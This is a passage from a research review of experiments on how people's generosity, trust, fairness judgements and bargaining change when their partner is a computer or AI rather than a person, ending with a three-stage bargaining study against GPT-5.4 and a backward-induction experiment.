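von Schenk and colleagues tested this cause directly by changing who received the machine's earnings. In the figures given earlier, adding a human beneficiary removed about 70% of the gap in generosity between a person and a machine whose earnings went to nobody. The remaining 6 points are a better measure of how people respond to the machine itself, because in both cases a person received the money.

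These figures combine a dictator game with a game in which a first mover either chose a fixed split of the money or let the second mover choose between two other splits. Giving up the fixed split could be kind or unkind, depending on who would have gained from that split, so the researchers could measure reciprocity, or how far second movers repaid kind or unkind treatment.

They used the choices to estimate how much weight participants put on the other side's earnings. If the weight is w, a participant values an outcome at (1 − w) times their own earnings plus w times the other side's. When participants were ahead of another person, w was 0.35, so they would give up about 53 pence to raise that person's earnings by £1. When they were ahead of a machine with a human beneficiary, w was about 0.25, equivalent to a little over 30 pence. When the machine had no beneficiary, or the instructions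 didn't mention one, w was close to zero.

Reciprocity followed the same pattern. A kind first move by a person raised w by 0.13. The effect was not reliably different when a machine made the move and a person received its earnings, but it disappeared when no one received them. It made little difference whether the recipient was an uninvolved participant or the machine's programmer, who was one of the experimenters and put the money back into the research budget.

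Participants who had to guess where the money went tended to guess in their own favour. After playing, 42% of them wrote that nobody received it, and only 4% thought the experimenters kept it. The researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 people who did not play, of whom 18% thought nobody received the money and 21% thought the experimenters did. Von Schenk and colleagues infer that the players preferred to believe their selfishness hurt no one. A different assistant coded the answers in each study, which could account for some of the difference, though the difference is large.

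Whether a person receives a machine's earnings matters less when people are deciding whether to take a risk. In *Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018), investors in a trust game could entrust any part of $10 to a person, to a robot, or to a robot whose earnings went to a person. The robots returned money as human trustees had in the past. Investors entrusted similar amounts in all three cases. The researchers had predicted this because in every case an investor could make money and learn how trustworthy people were. Karpus and colleagues similarly found that first movers trusted an AI about as often as a person, while second movers took advantage of it.

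The best-established cause of the difference in generosity is whether someone bears the cost, because von Schenk and colleagues varied this while participants still faced a machine. One result from Karpus and colleagues fits this explanation less well, because second movers still exploited the AI when told that its earnings would go to an institution it represented. People may care less about an institution than about an individual, but neither team compared the two.

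### Cooperation that may not be social

People give something even to machines whose earnings go to nobody, and economists usually attribute this to confusion about the game. Confusion doesn't explain why people cooperate less with machines than with other people. It does affect how to interpret the gap, because if some cooperation between people is also a mistake, social preferences account for less of that cooperation than they seem to.

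The standard experiment comes from Houser and Kurzban's *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments* (2002). Groups of four played ten rounds of a public goods game with 50 tokens each, and every contributed token returned half its value to each member. In some groups all four members were people. In others one person played with three computers, whose contributions matched the average in the human groups. These participants knew that they were playing with computers and could not influence the computers' contributions.

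Participants contributed 52.8% of their tokens in the human groups and 28.6% in the computer groups. Contributing to a group of computers can't help another participant or encourage anyone to cooperate, so Houser and Kurzban attributed all of the 28.6% to confusion. If people were equally confused in both kinds of group, as they assumed, confusion accounts for 28.6/52.8, or 54%, of contributions in the human groups.

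The comparison has weaknesses. Only 20 people, in five groups, played in the human condition. Announcing the computers' contributions in advance may have made the game easier to understand, in which case the estimate of confusion would be too low. Houser and Kurzban also acknowledge that some participants may have wanted to save the experimenters money or avoid looking greedy, or may not have believed the instructions.

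Later experiments fixed some of these problems and got similar results. *Can public goods experiments inform policy?* (Cotten, Ferraro and Vossler, 2005) describes two of them and reports a new one. In Ferraro and Vossler's 25-round experiment, every participant in a computer group had a "twin" in a human group who saw the same contributions. Participants also received a sealed envelope containing the computers' choices, which they could open at the end to check that the programs had not reacted to them.

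| Experiment | Participants | Contributed with people | Contributed with computers | Share attributed to confusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houser and Kurzban, ten rounds | 52 | 53% of tokens | 29% | 54% |
| Ferraro, Rondeau and Poe, one round | 85 | $2.14 of $12 | $1.16 | 54% |
| Ferraro and Vossler, 25 rounds | 160 | 32.5% of tokens | 16.8% | 52% |
| Cotten and colleagues, ten separate decisions | 53 | 35% of tokens | 27% | 75% |

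In a repeated game, purely selfish people may contribute to encourage others to do the same. Computers with fixed choices remove this motive along with any concern for others, which makes the two hard to separate. The one-round experiment helps with this problem because there is nobody to encourage, and its estimate was the same. However, its groups had 21 members and different payoffs, so the match could be a coincidence.

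These experiments show that people contribute a good deal even when nobody in the group can benefit, but they don't show that all of these contributions are mistakes. People may contribute when playing with computers out of a habit of sharing when others share, even if they understand the payoffs. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* notes a related objection, that playing with computers may be a different game or that people may make decisions differently in it. If so, contributions made when playing with computers are a poor measure of how confused people are when they play with one another.

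Several results fit either explanation. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (2016) found that people divide into the same behavioural types with computers as they do with other people. One type, the "conditional cooperators", match what others contribute, and economists usually interpret them as fair-minded. Cotten and colleagues found that doubling the return on contributions in groups of four raised the average contribution by 4.7 of 25 tokens among people playing with each other and by 5.0 among people playing with computers. A standard statistical model of their data estimated that participants would give up 4 to 16 cents to earn a computer player an extra dollar, about the same as for a person. Cotten and colleagues argue that confused participants were looking for clues about what to do, but someone acting from habit might respond to the same clues.

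Quiz answers give more direct evidence of confusion. After their experiment, Cotten and colleagues offered participants $1.50 for saying how much to contribute to earn the most money, and 13 of the 53 got it wrong. Some participants were therefore confused, but these 13 could not have produced all the contributions to computers. Even if a quarter of the participants in the computer groups had contributed every token, they would have contributed only 25% of the total endowment, and the actual figure was 27%. Cotten and colleagues point out that others may have been confused during the experiment and worked out the answer only when they saw the question. Habit could also explain some of the contributions.

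Results from simpler games favour the confusion explanation. Von Schenk and colleagues gave participants a simple choice between two payoffs. When the kinder option did not increase the total and no person received the machine's money, participants chose it only 3% to 5% of the time. If they had a strong habit of generosity, they should have chosen it more often. March also cites two experiments in which simpler rules and instructions reduced the apparent confusion. The estimate of one half therefore describes public goods games as experimenters usually present them, and shouldn't be applied to cooperation in general.

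It is also unclear whether people become less confused with practice. In Houser and Kurzban's experiment, contributions fell from 46% to 14% over ten rounds when people played with computers, but only from 62% to 51% when they played with each other. Houser and Kurzban concluded that people's growing understanding of the game could explain the whole decline between people. Ferraro and Vossler instead found that confused participants mostly lowered their contributions to follow their partners. In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2008) withheld the information that participants needed to understand the game. Learning while confused accounted for 41% of the change in contributions in the ordinary game, a figure they treat as a minimum. The evidence supports the view that learning explains some of the decline, but not that it explains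 all of it.

### Guilt and other emotions

People may also find machines easier to exploit because they feel less guilty afterwards. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016) argue for this explanation in *People Don't Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*. Von Schenk and colleagues see their results as consistent with it, since participants did not mind being ahead of a machine that earned money for nobody. Participants did mind when a person received the machine's earnings, so the absence of a victim may affect people's choices by reducing their guilt, in which case guilt is not a separate cause.

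Schniter and colleagues asked participants about their emotions after the trust game. Social emotions such as guilt, gratitude, anger and pride differed between human and robot partners, and depended partly on whether another person was affected. Contentment and frustration, which people can feel about their own earnings alone, did not differ. Yet investors entrusted similar amounts to robots and people, so differences in reported emotion alone can't explain the machine penalty.

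The findings on envy conflict. De Melo and Gratch (2015), in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, argue that envy persists with machines even though guilt does not. In *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo found that people performed worse alongside robots than alongside other people, under the same financial incentives. When workers were paid individually, they attributed the difference largely to a lack of envy towards robots. The difference was especially marked under team pay, which they attributed to a lack of altruism towards robots and of social pressure from them. Von Schenk and colleagues found that participants who were earning less than the other side gave its earnings almost no weight, whether it was a person or a machine. The role of envy may depend on whether people are dividing money or competing at work.

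Emotional displays allow a more direct test because experimenters can add them to a machine. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by de Melo and colleagues in which people cooperated more with agents that displayed emotions such as joy and sadness than with agents that did not. Cooperation with the emotional agents was close to the level between people. The displays evidently change behaviour, but people may have used them to predict the agent's next move without feeling anything for the agent.

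### What happens in the brain

Brain imaging offers evidence that doesn't rely on self-reports. McCabe, Houser and colleagues (2001), in *A functional imaging study of cooperation in two-person reciprocal exchange*, scanned 12 people while they played trust games for money with a person and with a computer. Seven of them consistently tried to cooperate with the person. In this group, parts of the prefrontal cortex, which people use to work out what others are thinking, were more active when they played with the person than with the computer. The other five showed no significant difference.

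McCabe and colleagues had expected cooperation to involve thinking about the partner's mind, and the result is consistent with that. But participants knew the computer followed fixed probabilities, so they had no reason to work out what it might do. A human partner who chose at random with known odds might have produced the same reduced activity. With groups of seven and five, finding a difference in one group but not the other is also weak evidence that the two groups differ.

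A 2013 experiment, *Neural correlate of human reciprocity in social interactions*, separated the partner's identity from its strategy. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with partners identified as human or computer, and each kind played either tit-for-tat or at random. Activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was associated with mutual cooperation when the partner was human and with one-sided defection when it was a computer. People seem to respond differently to the same outcomes depending on whether the partner is human or a computer, even when strategy is taken into account.

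Neither experiment shows that the brain activity caused anyone to cooperate. *The Prisoner's Dilemma paradigm provides a neurobiological framework* (2021), another imaging study, found that people cooperated 46% of the time with supposedly human partners and 34% with computers. Imaging can show which brain activity accompanies such a difference, but that activity might be a cause of people's choices, a consequence of them, or neither.

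### Whether the machine seems to have a mind

Psychologists distinguish between two qualities that people perceive in minds, experience (the ability to feel) and agency (the ability to plan and act). People usually attribute some agency to machines but almost no experience. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction that people would be more generous to a robot they saw as able to feel, and more willing to trust one they saw as able to plan.

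First, 730 Americans played a dictator game and a trust game with six robots, whose pictures ranged from plainly mechanical to almost indistinguishable from a person. They then rated each robot's experience and agency. Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in average gifts between the pictures, and perceived agency accounted for 65% of the variation in average amounts entrusted. Each percentage is based on only six averages, so these results are less impressive than they sound. The pictures also differed in other ways, such as attractiveness, that might have affected both the ratings and the amounts of money.

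To test for a causal effect, the researchers ran another experiment with 150 new participants, varying the robot's description rather than its picture. One sentence said the robot could or could not feel pain, and another said it could or could not plan its actions and control itself. Participants gave more in the dictator game to robots described as able to feel pain, and entrusted more to robots described as able to plan. Each effect held regardless of the robot's other described ability. The choice of picture, which had mattered in the larger experiment, no longer made a detectable difference.

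This is good evidence that descriptions of a machine's mind can change how people treat it, and that generosity and trust depend on different parts of the description. It is weaker evidence about what participants believed. Someone who reads that a robot feels pain and then decides how much money to give it may guess what the researchers hope to see. The sentence about planning could also have raised trust by suggesting that the robot was more likely to return the money.

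Oudah and colleagues included no human partners, so their results don't show how much of the machine penalty comes from machines seeming to lack a mind. Measuring that would require an experiment that includes human partners and varies both how the machine's mind is described and who receives its earnings. Perceived mind would be a separate cause if people were still less generous to a machine that earned money for a real person than to a human partner, but became equally generous when the machine was described as able to feel.

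## How people respond to unfair offers from a machine

A responder in the ultimatum game who turns down 10 cents out of a dollar gives up 10 cents to deny the proposer 90 cents. People often do this, and economists have two main explanations. Responders may see a stingy offer as a sign of bad intentions and pay to punish them, or they may dislike ending up with much less than someone else, whatever the cause. When the proposer is a person, both motives lead to the same rejection. Researchers have tried to separate them by having a machine make the offer, assuming that people won't see bad intentions behind it.

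The second explanation can be expressed with a 1999 model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. In this model, a responder who earns less than the proposer values an outcome at their own earnings minus α times the shortfall. Accepting 10 cents leaves the responder 80 cents behind the proposer, so accepting is worth 10 − 80α cents. Rejecting is worth zero because neither player gets anything. A responder therefore rejects 10 cents if α is above 0.125. An offer of 20 cents is worth 20 − 60α cents, so only responders with an α above one third reject it. The model does not depend on who or what proposed the split. If dislike of inequality were the only motive, people would reject the same offers from a machine as from a person, as long as a person received the machine's share.

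Many experiments don't meet that last condition. If a random device sets the split but another participant still collects the larger share, there is no bad intention, but the inequality between two people remains. A rise in acceptance then suggests that intentions matter. If a computer makes the offer and nobody collects its share, the bad intention and the inequality are both gone, so acceptance could rise for either reason.

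### The older laboratory evidence

In Sally Blount's 1995 experiments, responders accepted smaller shares when a random device had set the split than when a person who stood to gain had set it, which suggests that intentions matter. In a 2003 brain-imaging experiment by Sanfey and colleagues, people accepted unfair offers more often from a computer than from a human. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) cites three more experiments with the same result. In one of them, the human proposer was an actor sitting across from the participant, which must have made the contrast with a computer clearer.

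In *Money talks* (2014), 28 participants received offers of either half or a fifth of the money. They rejected 34% of the proposals from people and 18% of those from computers. These averages include the equal splits, of which participants rejected only 5%, so they must have rejected roughly 60% to 70% of the low offers from people and 25% to 35% of those from computers. Rejections of low offers fell from 56% to 38% when the stakes were raised.

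Other experiments from the same period did not find this difference. In *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* (2013), the proposer divided money among three players, one of whom had no say. Responders accepted 52% of the offers from people and 53% of those from a computer. When an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rate was 33% if it came from a person and 29% if it came from the computer. Treiman and colleagues also cite a 2013 experiment by Torta and colleagues in which people rejected unfair offers from a computer more often than those from a person.

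Despite these exceptions, some later papers treat the original finding as settled. For example, *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability and anger* (2024) states that people often reject low offers only when they believe their opponent is human.

### Ten cents from an AI

*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), a study from University College Dublin, tested how people respond to an unfair offer. The researchers told 630 people on the recruitment platform Prolific that they would play one round with either another participant or a recently developed AI. Every participant turned out to be the responder and saw the same offer of 10 cents from a $1 bonus.

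Among the 626 people in the analysis, 49.2% accepted the offer when told it came from an AI, and 37.5% accepted it when told it came from a person. The difference is 11.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 19 points. The offer was always the same, so the difference comes from what people were told about its source.

The effect is smaller than in the older experiments that found an effect. The AI label reduced rejections by about a fifth, from 62.5% to 50.8%, while the computer label in *Money talks* reduced them by almost half. The paper doesn't mention anyone who would receive the AI's share, so about half of the participants who faced the AI gave up 10 cents to keep 90 cents from a machine that couldn't spend it. A desire to punish a person, or envy of one, doesn't explain this very well. The Dublin researchers suggest that some people dislike an unequal split whoever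 proposes it, and that others may treat the AI as a social partner.

They attribute the higher acceptance to people expecting an AI to be guided by reason and responding by reasoning more themselves. They first tested for this expectation in a separate survey, where participants rated a typical AI's decisions at 8.35 and a typical person's at 4.33 on a scale from 1 (feeling) to 9 (reason). In the ultimatum game, participants rated the proposer after making their choice, and the difference in these ratings could statistically account for the difference in acceptance.

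This evidence is weaker because participants gave their ratings after responding to the offer and, as the researchers acknowledge, may have adjusted them to justify their response. In another survey, participants rated AI as 5.8 points more reliant on reason than on feeling, but in the ultimatum game the gap was only 1.3 points. Ratings of people were nearly the same in both. The questions and participants differed slightly, but receiving a 10-cent offer, or having just responded to it, may have made the AI seem less reasonable.

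A simpler possible explanation for the higher acceptance is that people blame an AI less for a bad offer. The researchers propose comparing the AI with a human proposer described in the instructions as "highly intelligent" or "devoid of emotional ability". If people accepted unfair offers from that person as often as from the AI, the belief about reason would be the better explanation.

### Experiments that found no difference or the opposite

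Treiman and colleagues found no reliable difference in how people responded to AI and human proposers in two online experiments with 213 and 335 participants. Each participant responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half from an AI and half from people. The researchers suggest that participants may have reacted less strongly to human proposers because they saw only an outline of a person, and that people may take less notice of their partner online than in a laboratory. But the Dublin experiment was also online and anonymous, so these features can't be the whole explanation.

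Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, varied the algorithm as well. Some participants faced one that mimicked people, others an optimiser, and others an algorithm that the researchers did not explain. Participants generally treated all three alike, and much as they treated people. But they were more willing to give up money when the algorithm's earnings went to a person.

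In *Inequity Aversion Toward AI Counterparts*, Borthakur and colleagues (2025) found that over 21 rounds, participants were more likely to reject an offer that favoured the proposer when it came from an AI than when it came from a human, and they reported more negative feelings afterwards. Their rejections of these offers were also more closely associated with heart-rate variability when the proposer was an AI, which the researchers take as a sign that emotion regulation plays a part in the response.

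When offers favoured the responder, the pattern reversed, and participants rejected more offers from people than from machines. Rejecting such an offer means giving up money to avoid being ahead. Participants did this less with a machine, which agrees with von Schenk and colleagues' finding that participants did not mind being ahead of a machine whose earnings went to nobody. The greater anger at low offers from a machine is harder to explain, since neither of the two standard motives predicts it.

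Dvorak and colleagues' British participants responded similarly when ChatGPT made the offer for another person. They raised the smallest offer they would accept, as Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) point out in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*

### Paying to avoid an AI bargainer

In these experiments, the researchers decided whether each participant faced a machine. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with 480 participants in which responders could choose to bargain with another person, a person who had an AI decision aid, or an autonomous AI acting for a person who had no part in the decision. Most chose a human opponent. Responders also demanded more money from the autonomous AI before they would agree to a deal.

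Expecting worse offers from the AI does not fully explain why people avoided it. Erlei and colleagues asked participants what they expected from each kind of opponent and rewarded accurate answers. Most of those who expected to earn more from the human proposer chose the human, and a large majority of those who expected to earn the most from the autonomous AI also avoided it. They paid no fee to do so, but by their own estimate they gave up income.

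Concern for the other side's earnings does not easily explain this choice, because the AI was also acting for a person. Responders may have objected to someone leaving the decision to a machine. They may also have chosen the human as the safer option, even at a lower expected payment, because they felt less sure of their predictions about the AI. Telling responders exactly how often the AI makes each offer would help separate these explanations.

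### What could reconcile the results

| Experiment | Machine proposer | Low offers from the machine, compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| *Agency matters!* (2013) | Computer | Little difference |
| *Money talks* (2014) | Computer | Rejected less |
| Treiman and colleagues (2023) | AI | No reliable difference |
| Ozkes and colleagues (2024) | Algorithm, with three descriptions | Little difference |
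| Dvorak and colleagues (2025) | ChatGPT deciding for a person | Rejected more |
| Borthakur and colleagues (2025) | AI | Rejected more |
| *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) | "Recently developed AI" | Rejected less |

Changing attitudes don't explain why the results differ, even though a "computer" in 2003 was an ordinary machine and an "AI" in 2025 can hold a conversation. Torta and colleagues found harsher treatment of computers in 2013, and the Dublin study found gentler treatment of AI in 2026. The number of rounds doesn't explain this either, because Dvorak's and the Dublin participants both played once and responded in opposite ways.

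Low stakes probably raise rejection rates overall, because people lose little by rejecting an offer that annoys them. The Dublin participants gave up 10 cents by rejecting, and Treiman and colleagues paid only 5% of the amount from one randomly chosen round. A $3 offer was therefore worth 15 cents if the computer drew that round, and about 0.6 of a cent on average. But low stakes don't explain why the annoyance is greater with a machine in one experiment and smaller in another.

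Who gets the machine's money may better explain why the results differ. When ChatGPT or an AI acted for a person, as in the experiments by Dvorak and by Erlei, responders demanded more from it than from a human proposer. When the Dublin researchers presented an AI with no apparent beneficiary, responders accepted more offers. If a person benefits, an unfair offer again creates inequality between two people, and responders may also resent that person for profiting from a decision left to a machine.

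A human beneficiary also gives responders a reason to accept, since rejecting takes money from someone who did not choose the offer. Theory alone therefore can't predict the direction of the effect. Ozkes and colleagues varied whether there was a beneficiary, and participants gave up more money when there was one. This result can reflect generosity in proposers, who give up money by offering a larger share, but spite in responders, who give it up by rejecting offers and so hurt the beneficiary too. The most useful next step would be a large one-round experiment in which responders receive the same low offer from a person or an AI, with and without a human beneficiary.

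People might also reject more offers from machines because rejecting them breaks no social norm. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this in October 2025 with 1,505 Americans, who rated how socially appropriate it would be to reject each possible split. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report what they thought others approved of. In one condition, the proposer was an LLM acting on a person's behalf.

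Participants judged rejecting a low offer about equally appropriate whether it came from the LLM or a person. When an offer gave the responder 60% or more of the money, they rated rejecting it more appropriate if it came from the LLM, by 0.12 to 0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1. The paper's general conclusion that rejecting a machine's offers is more acceptable therefore comes from offers that few people would want to reject. It doesn't explain the extra rejections of low offers in the experiments by Dvorak and Borthakur. Borthakur's participants also did the opposite with generous offers, rejecting them more often when they came from humans.

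Niszczota and Antoniou's other experiment may help to explain why people avoid an AI bargainer. They asked 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to judge splits of £10 in a dictator game. When an LLM had made the decision for someone, participants rated giving £3 as 0.18 less appropriate and an equal split as 0.20 less appropriate. They seem to have objected to the LLM deciding at all, as well as to it being greedy. In the ultimatum game, however, a separate group of Americans thought it no less appropriate for an LLM than for a person to reject an offer on someone's behalf.

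### Whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone

People may punish to tell an offender that the behaviour was wrong, or to make the offender suffer for it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment*, Eng and Yam (2026) asked whether punishing a machine serves these purposes. In their pilot study, participants regarded machines as capable of wrongdoing and punished them for it. In the first main study, people who had punished a machine felt less strongly that justice had been done than people who had punished a human.

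Two further studies replicated only some of these results, so Eng and Yam cautiously conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice. This would help explain why people reject machine offers less often, but only if they expect rejection to be unsatisfying. Someone angry about a low offer may reject it and only later find that doing so brought little satisfaction.

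Unfair treatment by a machine can also affect how people respond to others. *AI-induced indifference* reports four experiments with 2,425 participants. In the first, people who had received an unfair share of money from an AI were less likely than those who had received one from a human to pay to punish an unfair person in a later, unrelated decision. The researchers attribute this to participants blaming the AI less for its unfairness, which weakened their desire to punish the next offender. Lower blame fits the Dublin result better than the stronger negative feelings that Borthakur and colleagues recorded.

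### Rejecting offers to train an AI

People have a more practical reason to reject a machine's offer if the machine will learn from the rejection. Treiman and colleagues ran experiments mainly to test whether people change their choices for this reason. In the first experiment, 110 of the 213 participants were told that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session. The other 103 were told nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 than the second, but the groups' responses to offers of $4 to $6 did not differ reliably.

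These participants might have rejected unfair offers to increase their own later earnings. Their bonus in the later session would be three times as large a share of the amount at stake, so they stood to gain from a more generous AI. To test this, the researchers told 107 people in the second experiment that only other participants would meet the AI they trained. Another 127 expected to meet it themselves, and a control group of 101 again heard nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the control group, with no detectable difference between the two, so people who would never meet the AI apparently still wanted it to be fair to others.

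Treiman and colleagues suggest another possible explanation, that people trained the AI well for strangers because they hoped strangers would do the same for them. Participants also had to guess what the AI would learn, because the instructions didn't say whether it would use their choices to make fair offers, maximise its own earnings or do something else.

Participants in the training groups also saw a picture of a webcam and a reminder about training on every round, while the control group saw neither. Some of them may have rejected unfair offers because they felt watched, or because the reminders suggested what the researchers hoped to see. They also gave up less than a cent on average for each unfair offer they rejected. People might be less willing to reject unfair offers to teach an AI if it cost them a day's pay.

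The basic result held up in further work by the same team. *The consequences of AI training on human decision making* (2024) reports five experiments in which people changed their behaviour in the ultimatum game when they knew their choices would train an AI. Developers may therefore get unrepresentative data from people who know they are training a system. An AI that learned from these participants' rejections, for example, would overestimate how much people usually insist on a fair share.

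## Bargaining with a machine over several rounds

In the ultimatum game, a rejection ends the bargaining. Outside the laboratory, someone who dislikes an offer can usually make a counteroffer, though both sides lose something by delaying. Economists study this with the alternating-offer game, in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum that shrinks until they agree. To judge an offer, a player has to work out what would happen if they rejected it. People may depart from the equilibrium because they care about fairness or because they haven't done this calculation, and computer players can help researchers distinguish between these explanations.

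### The three-stage game, worked backward

Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a version of a game that Jack Ochs and Alvin Roth had tested in 1989. Player 1 offers player 2 some of 100 points. If player 2 rejects the offer, player 2 makes a counteroffer. If player 1 rejects that, player 1 makes a final offer, and if player 2 rejects it, both get nothing. Each stage of delay multiplies player 1's points by 0.6 and player 2's by 0.4, so delay hurts player 2 more.

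Working backward from the last stage gives the subgame-perfect equilibrium. At stage 3, player 2 should accept almost anything, so player 1 could keep nearly all 100 points. At stage 2, those points are worth 100 × 0.6 = 60 to player 1, so player 2 must offer about 60 and can keep about 40. At stage 1, those 40 points are worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to player 2, who should therefore accept anything above 16. Player 1 should offer about 16 and keep about 84. If the two players' discount factors are d₁ and d₂, the predicted offer is 100 × d₂ × (1 − d₁).

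Players who care only about money should also agree at once. An agreement at stage 1 gives them 100 points in total, while the equilibrium agreement at stage 2 would give them only 52.

### Students against GPT-5.4

Fu and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2026 with 78 students at the University of Osaka. Each student played ten rounds, with a new partner and a randomly assigned role each time, and earned 40 yen per point for one randomly drawn round. Twenty-six students bargained with each other. Another 26 bargained with GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not affect anyone's pay.

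The remaining 26 also faced GPT-5.4, but its earnings could go to a person. Each student had a 50% chance of being paid according to what the AI had earned in the same role against somebody else, rather than their own result. In both AI treatments, the model received the rules and the history of the current round, but no strategic advice or memory of earlier rounds.

| | Human opponent | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 with a human beneficiary |
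|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by students | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Opening offers of exactly half, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Students accepting opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Rounds that ended in agreement at stage 1 | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Rounds that ended without agreement | 8% | 2% | 0% |

Students offered the AI 3.5 points less than they offered each other, and far fewer proposed an equal split. Their offers to the AI were still more than twice the equilibrium offer of 16. The 3.5-point difference was only about a seventh of the gap between the offers students made to each other and the equilibrium offer.

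However, an offer of 16 would have been a mistake against this opponent. Fu and colleagues later gave GPT-5.4 every possible opening offer 100 times. It accepted 24 points in 30% of runs, 30 points in 62%, 34 points in 84% and 38 points in 98%. When it rejected an offer, it usually proposed giving the human 60 points, worth 36 after the delay. If the human accepted that counteroffer, an opening offer of 24 would earn about 48 points on average, and an offer of 34 or 38 would earn about 61. The students' average offer of 38 was therefore close to the most profitable one.

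Lower offers to the AI might reflect good judgement about what it would accept, as well as less generosity. Students who faced the AI were slightly more likely to report testing how low an offer their opponent would accept. But experience explains little of the gap in offers, which was already about 3 points in the first five rounds and only about 4 in the last five.

GPT-5.4 did not play the equilibrium either. As player 1, it offered exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. As player 2, it rejected 41 opening offers, and in 40 of those cases its counteroffer would have left it with less than it had refused. Its usual counteroffer of 60 is the one that equilibrium predicts, but it is worth only 16 points to player 2.

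The researchers also asked the model to explain its opening offers. In one representative explanation, the model wrote that a responder who rejected could get at most 16 points, the discounted value of receiving all 100 points at stage 3. The figure matches the equilibrium, but the reasoning is wrong. The responder, player 2, makes no proposal at stage 3, and at stage 2 could propose keeping up to 100 points, worth 40. The correct calculation multiplies 0.4 by (1 − 0.6), while the model's multiplies 0.4 by 0.4, so they agree only because of this game's discount factors.

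Over all ten rounds, students accepted low offers from a person and from the AI about equally often. In the last five rounds, they accepted low offers less often from people than from the AI. Fu and colleagues attribute this to students gradually coming to see people's low offers as deliberate. The difference is in the same direction as in the Dublin ultimatum experiment and opposite to what Fu and colleagues predicted, but it needs a separate test because they found it by splitting the data in two.

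They also report that in all 18 rejections of the AI's offers, the student's own counteroffer would have earned them less than the offer they rejected, compared with 11 of the 15 rejections between people. This difference is weak evidence about attitudes to AI, because the model nearly always offered 40 points, and a student who rejected 40 could not do better at stage 2 even by keeping everything. Human offers varied more, so a student could sometimes gain by rejecting one.

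### Why a beneficiary changed responses but not offers

When a person might receive the AI's earnings, students accepted almost all of its low offers and reached agreement earlier. Their opening offers to the AI hardly changed. Each group had only 26 students, who each made several decisions, but the rise in acceptance remained significant in a regression that accounted for this.

Fu and colleagues suggest that player 1's advantage explains the difference. Students who moved first earned an average of 51 points a round against people and 56 against the AI, and keeping this advantage may have mattered more to them than any concern for a beneficiary. Responders had no such advantage, and by rejecting an offer they would directly reduce another participant's possible earnings.

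A simpler explanation is that raising an offer takes more concern for the beneficiary than accepting a low one. Each point added to an offer moves from the proposer to the beneficiary. Without a strategic reason, only someone who cares about the beneficiary at least as much as about themselves would add one, and von Schenk and colleagues' participants cared much less than that even about human partners. Rejecting an offer of 40, by contrast, puts the AI's 60 points at risk as well as the responder's own 40. A little concern for the beneficiary could stop an annoyed responder from rejecting it, although von Schenk and colleagues found almost no such concern among people who were behind.

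The payment rule also halved the chance that students' own results would count. Rejecting an annoying offer should therefore have lost them less money on average, so the lower chance can't explain why they rejected fewer offers. A more serious weakness is that the instructions said only that students' own pay might depend on an AI's earnings. Students had to infer that the AI they were facing might earn money for somebody else. Most reported afterwards that they had understood this, but many said it had not strongly affected their decisions.

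### Fairness or limited reasoning

The Osaka experiment can't show how many students could have found the equilibrium, because playing it against GPT-5.4 would have reduced their earnings. Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, avoided this problem by using computer players that followed the equilibrium strategy and telling participants so.

Their game also had three rounds. The equilibrium opening offer was $1.25, and an equal split was $2.50. A sum of $5 that halves after each rejection produces these figures. The proposer in the third round could keep the whole $1.25, so the second-round proposer must offer $1.25 out of $2.50 and keeps the other $1.25. The first-round proposer must therefore offer $1.25.

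| Opponent | Average opening offer | Amount above equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | $2.11 | $0.86 |
| Computer player | $1.84 | $0.59 |
| Computer player, after instruction in backward reasoning | $1.22 | −$0.03 |

People offered the computer $1.84, which was 59 cents more than the equilibrium offer of $1.25. Concern for fairness to others and fear of an angry rejection can't explain the extra 59 cents, because people knew their opponent was a machine that played the equilibrium. Knowing this removed about 30% of the excess seen in offers to human opponents, and teaching people to reason backward removed the rest. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most of the departure from equilibrium came from limited calculation and some from fairness.

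What participants looked at provided further evidence. The screen hid the amount available in each round until the participant opened a box, and participants could not take notes. Someone reasoning backward should look at the last amount first, then compare it with the second, and so on. *Measuring cognition in economic decisions* (Crawford, 2015), a lecture on this kind of experiment, reports that about 10% of untrained participants playing each other never opened the last box. Some treated the opening round as an ultimatum game, others looked one round ahead, and some looked two rounds ahead as the theory requires. Participants whose searches were further from the backward pattern also made decisions further from the equilibrium.

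These searches alone do not prove limited reasoning, because a person who has already decided to offer about half has no need to look ahead. But that explains the generous offers to computers poorly. Participants trained in backward reasoning searched in roughly the predicted order when they played the computer, so the method can detect backward reasoning when people use it.

It is less clear how much of the excess comes from limited reasoning. Crawford attributes roughly half to cognitive limits and half to revenge, meaning responders' wish to punish unfair offers and proposers' expectation of that punishment. The larger share in the table may be too high because, as March noted, trained participants may simply have copied the strategy they were taught.

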